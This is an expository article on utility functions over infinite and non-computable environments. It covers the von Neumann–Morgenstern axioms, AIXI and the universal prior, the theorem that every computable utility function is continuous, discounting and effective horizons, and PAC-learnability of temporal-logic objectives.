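# Utility functions over infinite and non-computable environments

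## Utility, infinite histories and computability

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome an agent might face, with larger numbers for better outcomes. Economists and philosophers mostly apply the idea to limited outcomes, such as a sum of money. The theory of idealised agents applies it to whole histories that may never end, and to worlds that no computer program could generate. The usual definitions then need more care, because no agent can read an endless history before valuing it or simulate a world that no program generates.

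A standard test case comes from Abram Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). An agent may press a button on any day, and its utility is 10 if it ever presses and −10 if it never does. Pressing later does not reduce the utility, so waiting on any single day is not a mistake, although waiting forever is.

### Utility and gambles

An *outcome* describes how things turn out in every respect the agent cares about. A *gamble* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and its *expected utility* is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. If an agent gets utility 10 for pressing the button at some time and −10 for never pressing it, and has a 90 per cent chance of pressing it, its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8.

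John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known answer to why an agent should care about that average and not, say, the worst case. In the 1940s, they started from preferences between gambles, without assigning numerical values to outcomes, and asked which preferences can be described as maximising an average. Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, states their conditions as three axioms. The ordering axiom requires that the agent can compare any two gambles, and that if it likes Q at least as much as P, and R at least as much as Q, it likes R at least as much as P. The independence axiom concerns mixtures. Suppose the agent likes Q at least as much as P and is offered two coin tosses. Both give R on tails, but on heads one gives Q and the other gives P. The agent must like the toss containing Q at least as much as the other, since R is common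 to both. The Archimedean axiom rules out infinite differences in value by requiring that, if Q lies strictly between P and R, some mixture of P and R is worse than Q and another is better.

For gambles with finitely many possible outcomes, preferences satisfy these axioms exactly when some utility function ranks the gambles by expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero and unit, so if u represents the agent's preferences, au + b does too, for any positive a and any b. The values 10 and −10 in the button case therefore represent the same preferences as 1 and 0 (with a = 1/20 and b = 1/2).

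The theorem does not require the agent to do any arithmetic. Lopez-Wild quotes Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who wrote that people merely behave "as if they calculated and compared expected utility". The theorem also does not provide a general method for finding the utility function. With finitely many outcomes, one can list the utilities in a table, but with infinitely many, Lopez-Wild points out, an observer may know that a suitable function exists and still have no algorithm that computes it from the agent's preferences. The theorem also takes the probabilities as given, so an agent in an unfamiliar world needs another way to obtain them.

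### Histories, policies and environments

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) divides time into steps so that a whole course of events can be treated as one outcome. At each step the agent chooses an action from a finite set and then receives an observation from another finite set. In this model every observation comes with a numerical reward, though a utility function on histories doesn't need one.

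A *history* is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations. It is finite if it stops at some step and infinite if it continues forever. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action based on the history so far. An *environment* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, based on the history so far and the action the agent has just taken. These probabilities can't depend on the agent's future actions.

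A policy and an environment together determine the probability of every finite history. For example, if an agent always takes the same action and its environment shows it the result of one fair coin toss a day, each n-day history consistent with this policy has probability 2⁻ⁿ, and every other n-day history has probability zero. In a fixed environment, choosing a policy therefore means choosing a probability distribution over histories, so the agent can compare policies by expected utility.

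A history is easy to code in bits. With eight possible actions and four possible observations, each step takes three bits for the action and two for the observation, so an endless history becomes an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. For the button, one bit a day is enough, with 0 for waiting and 1 for pressing. In Demski's code, each bit instead records whether one basic statement about the physical world is true. The mathematics is the same, but a utility function on his sequences can depend on facts the agent never observes.

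An agent sees only a finite beginning of such a sequence, its *prefix*. There are 2ⁿ prefixes of length n, but no list can contain all the infinite sequences. Mathematicians therefore assign probabilities to *cylinder sets*. The cylinder set of 000, for example, contains every infinite sequence that begins with 000. These probabilities determine the probabilities of events that no prefix can confirm, such as the agent never pressing. If the agent presses with probability one half each day, the prefixes 0, 00 and 000 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The probability that it never presses is the limit of these values, zero. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) builds its general theory of utility on the space of infinite binary sequences, called Cantor space.

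### What a program can compute

The standard definition of a program is still based on the machines Alan Turing described in 1936. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and a tape divided into squares. At each step it reads the symbol on one square, and the table determines what it prints there, which way it moves and which internal state it enters. Because the machine has unlimited tape and time, if no Turing machine computes a function, no computer that anyone could build will compute it either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains. The Church–Turing thesis is the claim that Turing machines can compute everything that any finite procedure can. It is not a theorem, since "finite procedure" has no prior formal definition, but most computer scientists accept it.

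The *halting problem* is to find one program that decides, for every program, whether it eventually stops. No such program exists. If there were one, H, we could write a program D that runs H on D's own code and then does the opposite of what H predicts: D loops forever if H outputs "halts", and halts if H outputs "loops". H would therefore be wrong about D in either case. Turing proved that no program can decide whether a machine will ever print a given symbol, which is close to the question about the button. Suppose an agent runs some program for one more step each day and presses the button on the day the program halts. Each day's action is easy to compute, but no general method can determine from the program whether the agent will ever press the button. If the program halts, running it will reveal this in finite time, but running it can never reveal that it will continue forever.

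Utilities are real numbers, and most real numbers have infinitely many digits, so computing one means approximating it. A real number is *computable* if a program, given any whole number i, outputs a fraction within 2⁻ⁱ of it. Both π and e are computable. Avigad and Brattka (2012), in *Computability and analysis*, trace the idea to Émile Borel, around 1912, and describe a mistake in Turing's first version, which required a machine to write out the number's digits. If a program's approximations begin 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, the first binary digit is still unsettled, because the number may turn out to be slightly below one half. A 1937 correction fixed this. Borel had already noticed a related difficulty. If two computable numbers differ, enough precision will reveal it, but if they are equal, calculation may never confirm it. The same difficulty arises when an agent has to choose between actions with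 nearly equal utilities.

*Type-2 machines* compute functions whose input is an infinite sequence. They read the input and write onto a one-way output tape, so they cannot revise what they have already written. *Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) outlines how they work. A function on infinite sequences is *computable* if a program can output its value to any desired precision after reading finitely many symbols. Suppose that a 1 on day t adds 2⁻ᵗ to the utility of a history. After reading n days, a program can calculate the total to within 2⁻ⁿ, because all later days together add at most that much.

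Many functions in the theory of ideal agents fall short of this standard, by different amounts. A quantity is *lower semicomputable* if a program can approximate it from below, with estimates that never decrease and converge on the right value, but without any indication of how close they are. Ernst Specker constructed an example in 1949. One version numbers all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and defines S as the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every n whose program halts. A program can approximate S by running all the programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adding 2⁻ⁿ whenever program n halts. The total rises towards S without exceeding it, but we can't tell how close it is, because program 1, if it is still running, may yet halt and add a half. Anyone who could compute S to any precision could solve the halting problem, because once the running total is within 2⁻ⁿ of S, program n has either halted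 already or never will.

A quantity is *limit-computable* if a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right value. The guesses may move in both directions, and again there is no signal that they have settled. For example, a program can run two other programs in parallel to determine whether exactly one of them halts. Its guess starts as "no", changes to "yes" when one halts, and changes back to "no" if the other halts as well. The guess changes at most twice, so it settles, but an observer who sees "yes" never knows whether it will change again.

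Leike and Hutter compare such a procedure to an "anytime algorithm", which one can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. Limit-computable quantities are the hardest that an ordinary machine can approach in this way. To approach harder ones, a machine would need an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers halting questions. Leike and Hutter therefore propose that any model of a perfect agent should at least be limit-computable, or it could not guide practical research. This minimum is sensible but weak, because an agent that has to act now cannot tell whether its current guess is any good.

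### The universal prior and AIXI

An agent that does not know its environment needs probabilities over possible environments. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to obtain them from programs alone, at first for predicting sequences without actions. In his method, a general-purpose machine runs a program whose bits are chosen by fair coin tosses. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the probability that the machine's output begins with a given prefix is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over the programs that produce such an output. Regular sequences get higher probabilities than incompressible ones because short programs can produce them.

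The version for agents is a weighted mixture of environments, the *universal prior*. In Wyeth and Hutter's convention, each environment has weight 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. A 10-bit program gives a weight of 1/1024, and a 20-bit program gives about a millionth. No complete program in the programming language can be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from summing to more than 1. The agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule as observations arrive, so environments that predicted the observations well gain weight relative to the rest.

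The mixture covers every environment whose probabilities are lower semicomputable. This class is very large, but it may exclude an environment whose probabilities no program can compute. It also includes hypotheses that stop predicting at some point, so the probabilities of a history's continuations may sum to less than the probability of the history itself. Such an assignment is called a *semimeasure*.

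Solomonoff's prior is lower semicomputable but not computable, for the same reason as Specker's number. One can run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each one whose output begins with the right prefix, but nobody can tell which of the remaining programs will contribute. The probability of the next symbol is harder to compute because it is the ratio of two such increasing estimates, and this ratio can rise or fall during the calculation. Leike and Hutter list it as limit-computable and nothing stronger.

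AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, is the agent that maximises expected reward under the universal prior. For each available action, it averages over the possible observations and assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Rewards are usually *discounted* by weights on each time step that have a finite sum, so the distant future counts for little. Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a more general utility function on histories.

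No version of AIXI is computable. Leike and Hutter prove this by constructing, for any program that supposedly computes AIXI's policy, an environment that defeats it. The environment runs a copy of the program and gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what the copy does. Once the agent deviates, the environment gives reward 1 at every step. Since this environment is itself computable, it has some positive weight w in the prior. If the program does compute AIXI's policy, AIXI never deviates and always receives 0. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions, so its estimate of future reward falls towards 0 and eventually drops below w. But deviating would yield the full reward in this environment, so its expected value is at least w. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its policy.

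A nearly optimal policy is easier to compute than an optimal one. An exact maximiser has to detect when two actions have equal value, which is Borel's difficulty again, but an agent that only needs to come within a small margin of the optimum can ignore differences below that margin. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that a limit-computable, nearly optimal policy exists for AIXI. If the agent already knows its environment, and the environment and discounting are both computable and never break off, a nearly optimal policy is fully computable, because the agent can stop planning once all remaining rewards together are too small to matter.

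### Four questions about a utility function

Asking whether a utility function over infinite histories is "coherently defined" conflates four questions, and the answers can differ for the same function.

*Existence* means that the definition assigns exactly one number to every history. The button preference meets this condition because every infinite sequence either contains a 1 or does not. A plain sum of daily payoffs can fail to meet it. If the payoffs alternate between 1 and −1, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 and never converges.

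An agent cannot evaluate the utility function for the button preference because the function is not computable. After any number of zeros, the history may still be worth 10 or −10, so no program can approximate its value after reading finitely many symbols.

The *expected value* depends on the probabilities as well as on the utility function. If utility stays between fixed bounds, as it does for the button, the expected value exists even though no program can evaluate the function. If utility is unbounded, the expected value may not be finite. For example, suppose an agent tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and its utility is 2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. The agent can calculate its utility as soon as heads appears, but each n adds 2⁻ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite.

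There may be no best policy even when every policy has a finite expected value. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, with a reward of 1 − 1/t if it does so at step t. Waiting one more step always gives slightly more reward, but waiting forever gives none, so for every policy there is a better one. Discounting excludes such cases. If rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and the lists of actions and observations are finite, then an optimal policy exists in every environment that the universal prior covers. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. The button preference has no discounting, yet it has many best policies, since pressing on the first day and pressing on the thousandth both get the full 10.

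## Why a computable utility function must be continuous

The button preference is not computable because of one history, the endless string of 0s. This follows from a general theorem that any utility function on infinite histories that a program can compute is continuous. A utility function u is *continuous* at a history w if, for every margin ε, there is a length n such that every history with the same first n symbols as w has a utility within ε of u(w). The function is continuous if this holds at every history.

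### The proof

Suppose a program P computes u. For any history w and margin ε, P halts after finitely many steps when run on w with margin ε/2. It reads at most one symbol per step, so it reads only from some finite prefix of w, say the first n symbols. Its output q is within ε/2 of u(w).

If we run P with the same margin ε/2 on another history w′ that has the same first n symbols, P reads the same symbols in the same order, so it takes the same steps and halts with the same output q. Since P is correct for every history, q is also within ε/2 of u(w′). Therefore u(w) and u(w′) differ by at most ε, as continuity requires.

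Lopez-Wild calls this a fundamental theorem of computable analysis. The proof assumes only that P reads finitely many symbols and does the same thing whenever it reads the same symbols. It puts no limit on what P does between reading one symbol and the next, so it would still hold if P had an oracle that answers every halting question. Continuity is therefore a condition on how much of the history a utility depends on, and faster or more powerful hardware does not relax it.

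### The button again

The proof also gives a lower bound on the error for the button preference. If a program reads n zeros and then outputs a value within 1 of the correct one for the all-zero history, it outputs the same value for a history that starts with n zeros followed by a 1, and that output is wrong by at least 19.

The function is continuous at every other history, because once a program has read a 1 the utility is settled. Removing the one history where the function is discontinuous would also remove the preference, since every remaining history contains a 1 and has utility 10.

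Every computable version of the button preference must be continuous, so it penalises long delays, although the original does not. The later the agent first presses the button, the longer its history matches the all-zero history, in which it never presses. If never pressing is worth −10, continuity therefore requires the utility of first pressing on day t to approach −10 as t grows. For example, if that utility is −10 + 20 × 0.99ᵗ, pressing on day 1 is worth 9.8, pressing on day 100 about −2.7 and pressing on day 459 about −9.8.

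The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not rule out the original utility function. Its expected value always exists, and ranking gambles over histories by expected utility satisfies all three axioms. The Archimedean axiom, which textbooks often call "continuity", concerns small changes in the probabilities of a mixture. It does not require histories that agree for a long time to have similar utilities.

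Lopez-Wild imposes the missing condition directly on preferences. He calls a preference relation computable continuous if, roughly, small changes to a gamble never reverse a strict preference, and a program can list everything strictly better and everything strictly worse than any given simple gamble. A simple gamble has finitely many outcomes, taken from a standard list, with fractions as probabilities. He proves that such preferences, together with the independence and Archimedean axioms, yield a computable utility function, and he proves the converse for a class of spaces that includes infinite sequences over a finite alphabet. The button preference fails his condition because, for every t, "press on day t for certain" is strictly better than a gamble worth 0, but as t grows these options converge on "never press", which is strictly worse than that gamble.

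### Discounting and the effective horizon

The standard example of a computable utility function is the discounted sum of rewards. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let the reward at step t have weight (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹, where the *discount factor* γ is a computable number between 0 and 1. The factor 1 − γ normalises the sum, so a reward of 1 at every step gives a utility of 1.

The weights of all steps after the first H add up to γᴴ, so a program that sums the first H weighted rewards gets a result at most γᴴ below the true utility. To guarantee a precision of 0.01, it needs γᴴ ≤ 0.01, which means reading at least ln 0.01 / ln γ rewards, rounded up. This is 44 rewards for γ = 0.9, 459 for γ = 0.99 and 4,603 for γ = 0.999.

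This number is the *effective horizon*. It depends on the discount factor and the precision ε. For γ close to 1 it is roughly ln(1/ε) / (1 − γ), so it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. It also depends on the scale of the utility function. Without the normalising factor, the remaining rewards can add up to γᴴ/(1 − γ), and a precision of 0.01 takes 66 steps instead of 44 for γ = 0.9, or 917 instead of 459 for γ = 0.99. Undiscounted criteria have no such horizon and need separate treatment.

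### Continuous functions that no program computes

The converse of the theorem is false, because a continuous utility function can be uncomputable. For example, number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define the utility of a binary history as the sum of 2⁻ᵗ over all days t on which the history has a 1 and program t halts.

This function is continuous, like the discounted sum, because everything after day n contributes at most 2⁻ⁿ. But no program can compute it. If one could, we could run it on the history whose only 1 is on day t and get the utility to within a quarter of 2⁻ᵗ. That is precise enough to distinguish a utility of 2⁻ᵗ from 0, so we could determine whether program t halts, which no program can do for every t.

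Changing the zero and unit of the utility function does not make it computable. The agent prefers the history with a single press on day t to the all-zero history exactly when program t halts, so computing its preferences would require solving the halting problem.

This function and the button preference fail to be computable for different reasons. With an oracle for halting questions, a program could look up each hₜ and evaluate the weighted sum to any precision. The same oracle is useless for the button preference if the program receives the history one symbol at a time, because the missing information lies in the unread part of the history. (It would help if someone supplied a program that generates the history, since "does this program ever print a 1?" is a question the oracle can answer.)

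### Bounds and best histories

The length n in the definition of continuity may differ from one history to another. If the alphabet is finite, however, a single n works for all histories, because the space of histories is *compact*.

For a fixed error margin, a prefix is *unsettled* if the program computing u needs to read beyond it to answer within that margin. Suppose there were infinitely many unsettled prefixes. Since there are only finitely many possible first symbols, at least one of them must begin infinitely many unsettled prefixes. By the same argument, we can choose a second symbol to follow it, then a third, and so on. These choices form an infinite history on which the program never reads enough to answer, which contradicts the assumption that it halts on every history. So there are only finitely many unsettled prefixes, and some length H exceeds the lengths of them all. The program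 can therefore answer after reading H symbols of any history.

A program can also find H by trying H = 1, 2, 3 and so on, as *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows. For each H, it runs the utility program on every string of length H, and moves on to the next H if the utility program asks for a symbol past the end of a string. The compactness argument guarantees that this search stops.

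We can think of a continuous utility function over a finite alphabet as a series of finite tables, one for each margin of error. Each table lists an approximate utility for every prefix of length H. The function is computable if a program can print all the tables. For the sum with halting weights, the tables exist, but no program can print them all.

It follows that the utility function is bounded. The table for a margin of 1 has finitely many entries, so one of them is the largest, and no history has a utility more than 1 above it. The payoff of 2ⁿ for a first head on toss n is unbounded, so no choice of utility for the endless run of tails can make it continuous. Boundedness depends on the finite alphabet. If a single observation could be any whole number, a program could output the first observation as the utility and halt, and the function would be computable but unbounded.

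A continuous utility function also has a best history. Let M be the smallest number that no utility exceeds. Divide the histories into groups by their first symbol. There are finitely many groups, so in at least one of them the utilities still come arbitrarily close to M. Choose that group, divide it by the second symbol, and so on. This produces an infinite history w such that, for every prefix of w, some histories with that prefix have utilities as close to M as we like. By continuity, histories that share a long enough prefix with w have utilities close to u(w), so u(w) = M.

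The best history may be impossible to generate even when the utility function is computable. For example, suppose every binary history starts at utility 0 and loses 2⁻⁽ᵗ⁺ˢ⁾ for each program t that, given input t, halts after s steps and outputs the history's t-th bit. A program can compute this utility to within 2⁻ⁿ by reading n bits and running the first n programs for n steps each. The best histories avoid every deduction and have utility 0. Such histories exist because, whenever program t halts on input t, the t-th bit can differ from its output. But suppose program p generated one of them, printing bit t when given t. On input p it would halt and print bit p, so the history would incur a deduction. Every history that a program can generate therefore has utility below 0, although some come as close to 0 as one likes. A computable agent with this utility function can do nearly as well as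 possible but can't reach the maximum on its own.

### When there is no best policy

An agent chooses a policy, and the resulting history also depends on the environment. The argument that a best history exists also applies to policies if the utility function is continuous and the sets of actions and observations are finite. Two policies that act alike for the first H steps give every prefix of length H the same probability, so their expected utilities differ by at most the margin for that H. There are only finitely many ways to choose actions for H steps, so narrowing them down as before produces a best policy. Wyeth and Hutter use compactness and continuity in this way to show that their generalised AIXI has an optimal policy.

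The example without a best policy, in which an agent that first acts at step t receives a reward of 1 − 1/t, breaks the continuity condition at the history in which the agent never acts. Nearby histories, in which the agent acts very late, have utilities close to 1, but never acting has utility 0. We could make the function continuous by assigning utility 1 to never acting. The best policy would then be to wait forever, which the original utility function was meant to discourage. A more practical response is to accept a small loss. Acting at step 100 gives 0.99, and no policy can improve on that by more than 0.01.

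Continuity is sufficient for a best policy but not necessary, as the ordinary button preference shows. Whether the button preference has a best policy depends on the environment. Suppose the agent has a single attempt, and an attempt at step t works with probability 1 − 1/t. The utility is 10 if the button ever works and −10 otherwise. Attempting at step t has expected utility 10 − 20/t, which is 9 at step 20 and 9.9 at step 200. This keeps rising with t but never reaches 10, and never trying gives −10. There is therefore no best policy, even though the environment is computable and the utility function takes only two values.

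### How far "ever", "never", "infinitely often" and "on average" are from computable

Suppose a history records a 1 for each day on which some event happens and a 0 for every other day, and has utility 1 if it meets a goal and 0 if it doesn't. The goal "the event happens at some time" then gives the button preference on another scale. This utility function is lower semicomputable because a program can output 0 until it reads a 1, and output 1 from then on. For the goal "the event never happens", the program outputs 1 until it reads a 1, and outputs 0 from then on. Both functions are discontinuous only at the all-zero history, and both are limit-computable because the program's estimate changes at most once.

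"The event happens infinitely often" is much further from computable. Any prefix can continue with 0s forever or with 1s forever, so no finite observation confirms or refutes the goal, and the function is discontinuous at every history. It isn't even limit-computable, meaning that no program can revise its output as it reads and always settle on the right answer. Suppose such a program existed. If it reads 0s for long enough, it must eventually output "no", because a history that ends in 0s forever does not meet the goal. We can then give it a single 1, followed by 0s until it outputs "no" again, and repeat. The resulting history contains infinitely many 1s, but the program outputs "no" infinitely often and never settles on "yes". An oracle for halting questions does not help, since the argument depends only on what the program has read.

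The long-run average is the limit of the share of 1s in the first n days. Changing finitely many days doesn't affect it, so a prefix gives no information about it. If the limit exists, the running average is a sequence of guesses that converges on the right value, and on such histories the long-run average is easier than "infinitely often". But the limit may not exist. If the history alternates between blocks of 0s and 1s, each twice as long as the one before, the running average swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 forever. A common remedy is to use the *lower limit*, the lowest value that the running average keeps coming arbitrarily close to, which is 1/3 in this case.

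The lower limit of the running average is defined for every history, but it is at least as hard to determine as whether a history has infinitely many 1s. Suppose we rewrite a history day by day, replacing each 0 with a 1 and each 1 with one or more 0s, continuing until the running average of the new history falls below one half. If the original has finitely many 1s, the new history ends in 1s forever and its average tends to 1. If the original has infinitely many 1s, the new history's lower limit is at most one half. Any program whose guesses converged on the lower limit would therefore also settle whether the original has infinitely many 1s, which no program can do.

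### Learning from finitely many samples

An agent in an unknown environment must not only evaluate histories but also find a good policy from limited experience, and continuity matters for both. The research on learning concerns *Markov decision processes*, environments with finitely many states in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent doesn't know these probabilities and can only sample from them. An objective is *PAC-learnable* ("probably approximately correct") if, for any ε and δ, an algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

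In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". They proved that such a goal is PAC-learnable if and only if it is *finitary*, meaning that for some fixed N, the first N steps of any history determine whether it meets the goal. "The light is on for the first 100 steps" is finitary, but "the light eventually comes on" and "the light always stays on" are not.

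Their argument for "eventually" uses two small environments. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to the goal with a small probability p, the other leads to a permanent trap with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The two environments differ only in which action can lead to the goal. The right policy reaches the goal with probability 1, and the wrong one never does. The agent can only guess until it has seen one of the rare transitions, and the probability of seeing one in N samples is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. An algorithm that succeeds with probability 1 − δ in both environments therefore needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples when p is 0.1, 1,609 when it is 0.001, and about 1.6 million when it is one in a million. All of these environments have three states and two actions, so no bound on the number of samples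 that depends only on the number of states and actions can hold for all of them.

To extend the result to every goal that is not finitary, Yang and colleagues show that each such goal has a repeating history in which no finite number of repetitions settles whether the goal is met. For "always a", the infinite history aaa… meets the goal, but a single b after any number of repetitions would violate it. They then build two environments in which the rare transition determines whether the goal is met. The result holds even if the learner can sample any state and action without having to reach that state first. They also ran several existing algorithms on the small example, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and found that the algorithms needed more samples to reach a 90 per cent success rate as p fell.

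Discounting removes the problem by making the rare transition unimportant. If reaching the goal at step t is worth 0.99ᵗ and p is one in a million, even the right action has an expected value of only about 0.0001, so a learner that picks the wrong action loses almost nothing.

Yang and colleagues generalised this observation in 2023 by proving that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable in terms of samples, where *uniformly* means that one horizon works for all histories. If the objective is also computable, it is PAC-learnable with a bounded amount of computation. Both results assume that the sets of states and actions are finite, that the objective is bounded, and that the agent may reset the environment to its initial state while it learns. The proof takes the horizon H for a margin of ε/2 and replaces the objective with one that depends only on the first H steps. It then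 treats every history of up to H steps as a separate state, with a single reward at the end, and applies a known algorithm for fixed-length problems.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it may sound, because the definition doesn't require the number of samples to be manageable. With ten states, two actions and a horizon of 44 steps, the construction treats about 10⁵⁷ full-length histories as states. Far better algorithms exist for an ordinary discounted sum, but the general theorem doesn't show that every computable objective has one.

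For temporal-logic goals, continuous and finitary mean the same thing, so the positive and negative results together cover every case. Such a goal has only the values 0 and 1, so if histories that share a prefix of length H must have values less than 1 apart, they must have the same value. For other objectives, continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. The 2023 paper's counterexample gives utility 0 to the single sequence abaabaaab…, with ever-longer runs of a's, and utility 1 to every other sequence. The paper describes all policies as equally good, but a policy with memory can be designed to produce this sequence. The example still works because any policy that looks only at the current state produces the sequence with probability zero, so a learner can return any such policy without taking any samples.

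One way around the negative result is to replace the goal with a similar, continuous one. Yang and colleagues show that their theorem covers a version of temporal logic in which each operator expires with a fixed probability at every step. If "eventually" has a 1 per cent chance of expiring per step, an event at step t has a weight of roughly 0.99ᵗ, which is a form of discounting. Lowering the expiry probability brings the objective closer to the original goal, but for any fixed probability there are environments in which the important transition is too rare to have much effect on the objective.

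The alternative is to keep the goal and assume more about the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, add one parameter, the *ε-recurrence time*, which is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, a run has entered a set of states it can never leave and has visited each of them twice. By then, its long-term behaviour can be determined from its short-term behaviour. Their algorithm explores because it treats rarely tried actions as leading to success. It stops once it has tried every relevant action often enough. The number of samples it needs is polynomial in the recurrence time and the other parameters.

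This time can be hard to know in advance. In the example with the goal and the trap, it is about 2,300 steps when p = 0.001 and ε = 0.1. Perez and colleagues also give an upper bound that requires knowing only the number of states and the smallest positive transition probability. For the same example, that bound is about 18 billion steps.

Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, compare how many samples different objectives require per state-action pair. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a discounted sum requires 1/((1 − γ)³ε²), so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the number by 1,000. Eventually reaching a target requires B/ε², where B bounds how long the agent can take to settle into its permanent behaviour. Visiting a target infinitely often requires 1/p + B/ε², where p is a lower bound on certain transition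 probabilities, and Wagner and colleagues prove that the 1/p term is unavoidable. The long-run average has no such term, but it also depends on how much reward varies before the average dominates.

Learning whether a process visits a target state infinitely often is harder here than learning the average. Suppose the process stays in one state but has a one-in-a-million chance per step of visiting the target and coming straight back. It will visit the target infinitely often with probability 1, but if the chance were zero, it would never visit. The long-run share of time at the target differs by only about a millionth between the two cases, so a learner estimating the average can ignore the difference. To determine whether the visits happen infinitely often, a learner has to see the transition at least once, which takes about a million samples. If it has not seen the transition after a million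 samples, the true chance may still be one in a billion. The lower bound on p therefore has to come from prior knowledge of the environment.

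## Whether an agent must be able to compute its utility function

The continuity theorem counts against the button preference only if agents must have computable utility functions. The usual argument that they must has three premises:

1. Real agents are computable, meaning that a program could reproduce their behaviour.
2. An agent uses its utility function by evaluating it on worlds.
3. Worlds are endless, and a description of a world settles every fact about it.

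An agent's utility function must therefore be a computable function on infinite sequences. Every such function is continuous, so no real agent could have the button preference.

### Reductive utility

Demski sets out a view of this kind, called "reductive utility", in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. The view has three tenets: an agent's beliefs are about worlds, each of which is a possible physical configuration of the whole universe; the agent's preferences take the form of a utility function from worlds to real numbers; and that function is computable.

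The first two tenets alone imply that nothing outside the world can affect utility, so if there are moral facts, the physical facts must determine them. They also imply that an agent that values beauty or consciousness needs a utility function that can detect these things in a description of particles.

Demski states the view in order to reject it. He had heard it in conversation but had never seen a written defense of it, and he admits he may be attacking a straw man. He later called his framing a false dichotomy because it combined three points he could have made separately: that beliefs can be about events instead of worlds, that utility can also be assigned to events, and that an uncomputable utility function then seems less strange. The view's tenets are also separable, since someone can hold that utility depends on complete physical worlds and still deny that a program must be able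 to compute it. The computability tenet therefore needs its own argument, and the main one offered rests on the three premises above.

### Computable behaviour

The premise that real agents are computable is the least controversial. Lopez-Wild calls it a permissive assumption for humans, other animals and existing algorithms. If psychologists who model the mind as a statistical reasoner are right, humans are limited to what they can compute *efficiently*, which is much less than everything that is computable.

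But he then defines a computable agent as one whose probability and utility functions are both computable, which is a stronger condition than computable behaviour. The very simple policy "press on the first day" is optimal for both the button preference and the continuous version that penalises delay. A program can follow this policy without computing either utility function, so we cannot infer from the policy's computability which one the agent has.

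One might reply that a utility function only summarises the agent's own judgements, and that a computable agent cannot make uncomputable judgements. Whether this reply succeeds depends on how the agent uses its utility function and on what counts as a world. Suppose a program with the button preference receives outcomes in the form "first press on day t" or "never". It can make every comparison the preference requires, since any press beats "never" and all presses are equally good. It has difficulty only when it must work out from an endless string of symbols which description applies.

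### Having a utility function without evaluating it

Many decision theorists deny that agents evaluate utility functions at all. On the *representational* reading, an observer uses a utility function to describe an agent's preferences, and the agent need not contain anything corresponding to it. Lopez-Wild quotes the philosopher James Joyce: "No sensible person should ever propose expected utility maximization as a decision procedure". Joyce requires only that a third party who knew the agent's preferences could represent them in this way. An agent that presses the button at once, but would accept any delay that did not risk never pressing it, meets this requirement with the values 10 and −10.

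Other theorists think that utilities are psychologically real. Some hold that people can find their utilities by introspection and should calculate with them, while others hold that an observer has to infer them. David Lewis took probabilities and utilities as his starting point, but thought it very unlikely that any real person could store functions so rich in information. Much of Bayesian cognitive science assumes that some part of the brain represents probabilities and utilities and calculates with them. If so, whatever that part calculates is computable. But its input is a finite summary of the situation, so the result is an estimate of how good an option is, not the utility of a complete world.

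An agent can also compare options without evaluating any world. A general cannot calculate the probability of winning a war from everything he knows, but he can tell that some moves make victory more likely. Someone who finds a $100 bill picks it up without first deciding how to spend it. In the button example, a short proof shows that pressing today is optimal, because every history in which the agent presses today is worth 10 and no history is worth more.

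A defender of the premise can ask where such estimates come from. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, learned to judge unfinished positions from the results of finished games, and a program can easily determine who won a finished game. Demski accepts that this gives some reason to expect utility to be computable on fully specified worlds. The comparison is imperfect, however, because an endless history never finishes. With a discounted sum, an agent can at least learn the utility of its history to within a small margin by waiting for the effective horizon to pass. With the button preference, it learns the result if it presses, but it can never observe the loss from never pressing and has to know about that loss from the statement of the goal. This is a disadvantage for an agent that learns only from feedback, but not for one that can reason about its stated goal.

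### Computing a utility function from preferences

An observer may need to evaluate an agent's utility function even if the agent never does. An economist who predicts choices by comparing expected utilities needs the function, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not show how to find it when there are infinitely many outcomes. Lopez-Wild's theorem gives conditions under which it can be found from the agent's preferences alone.

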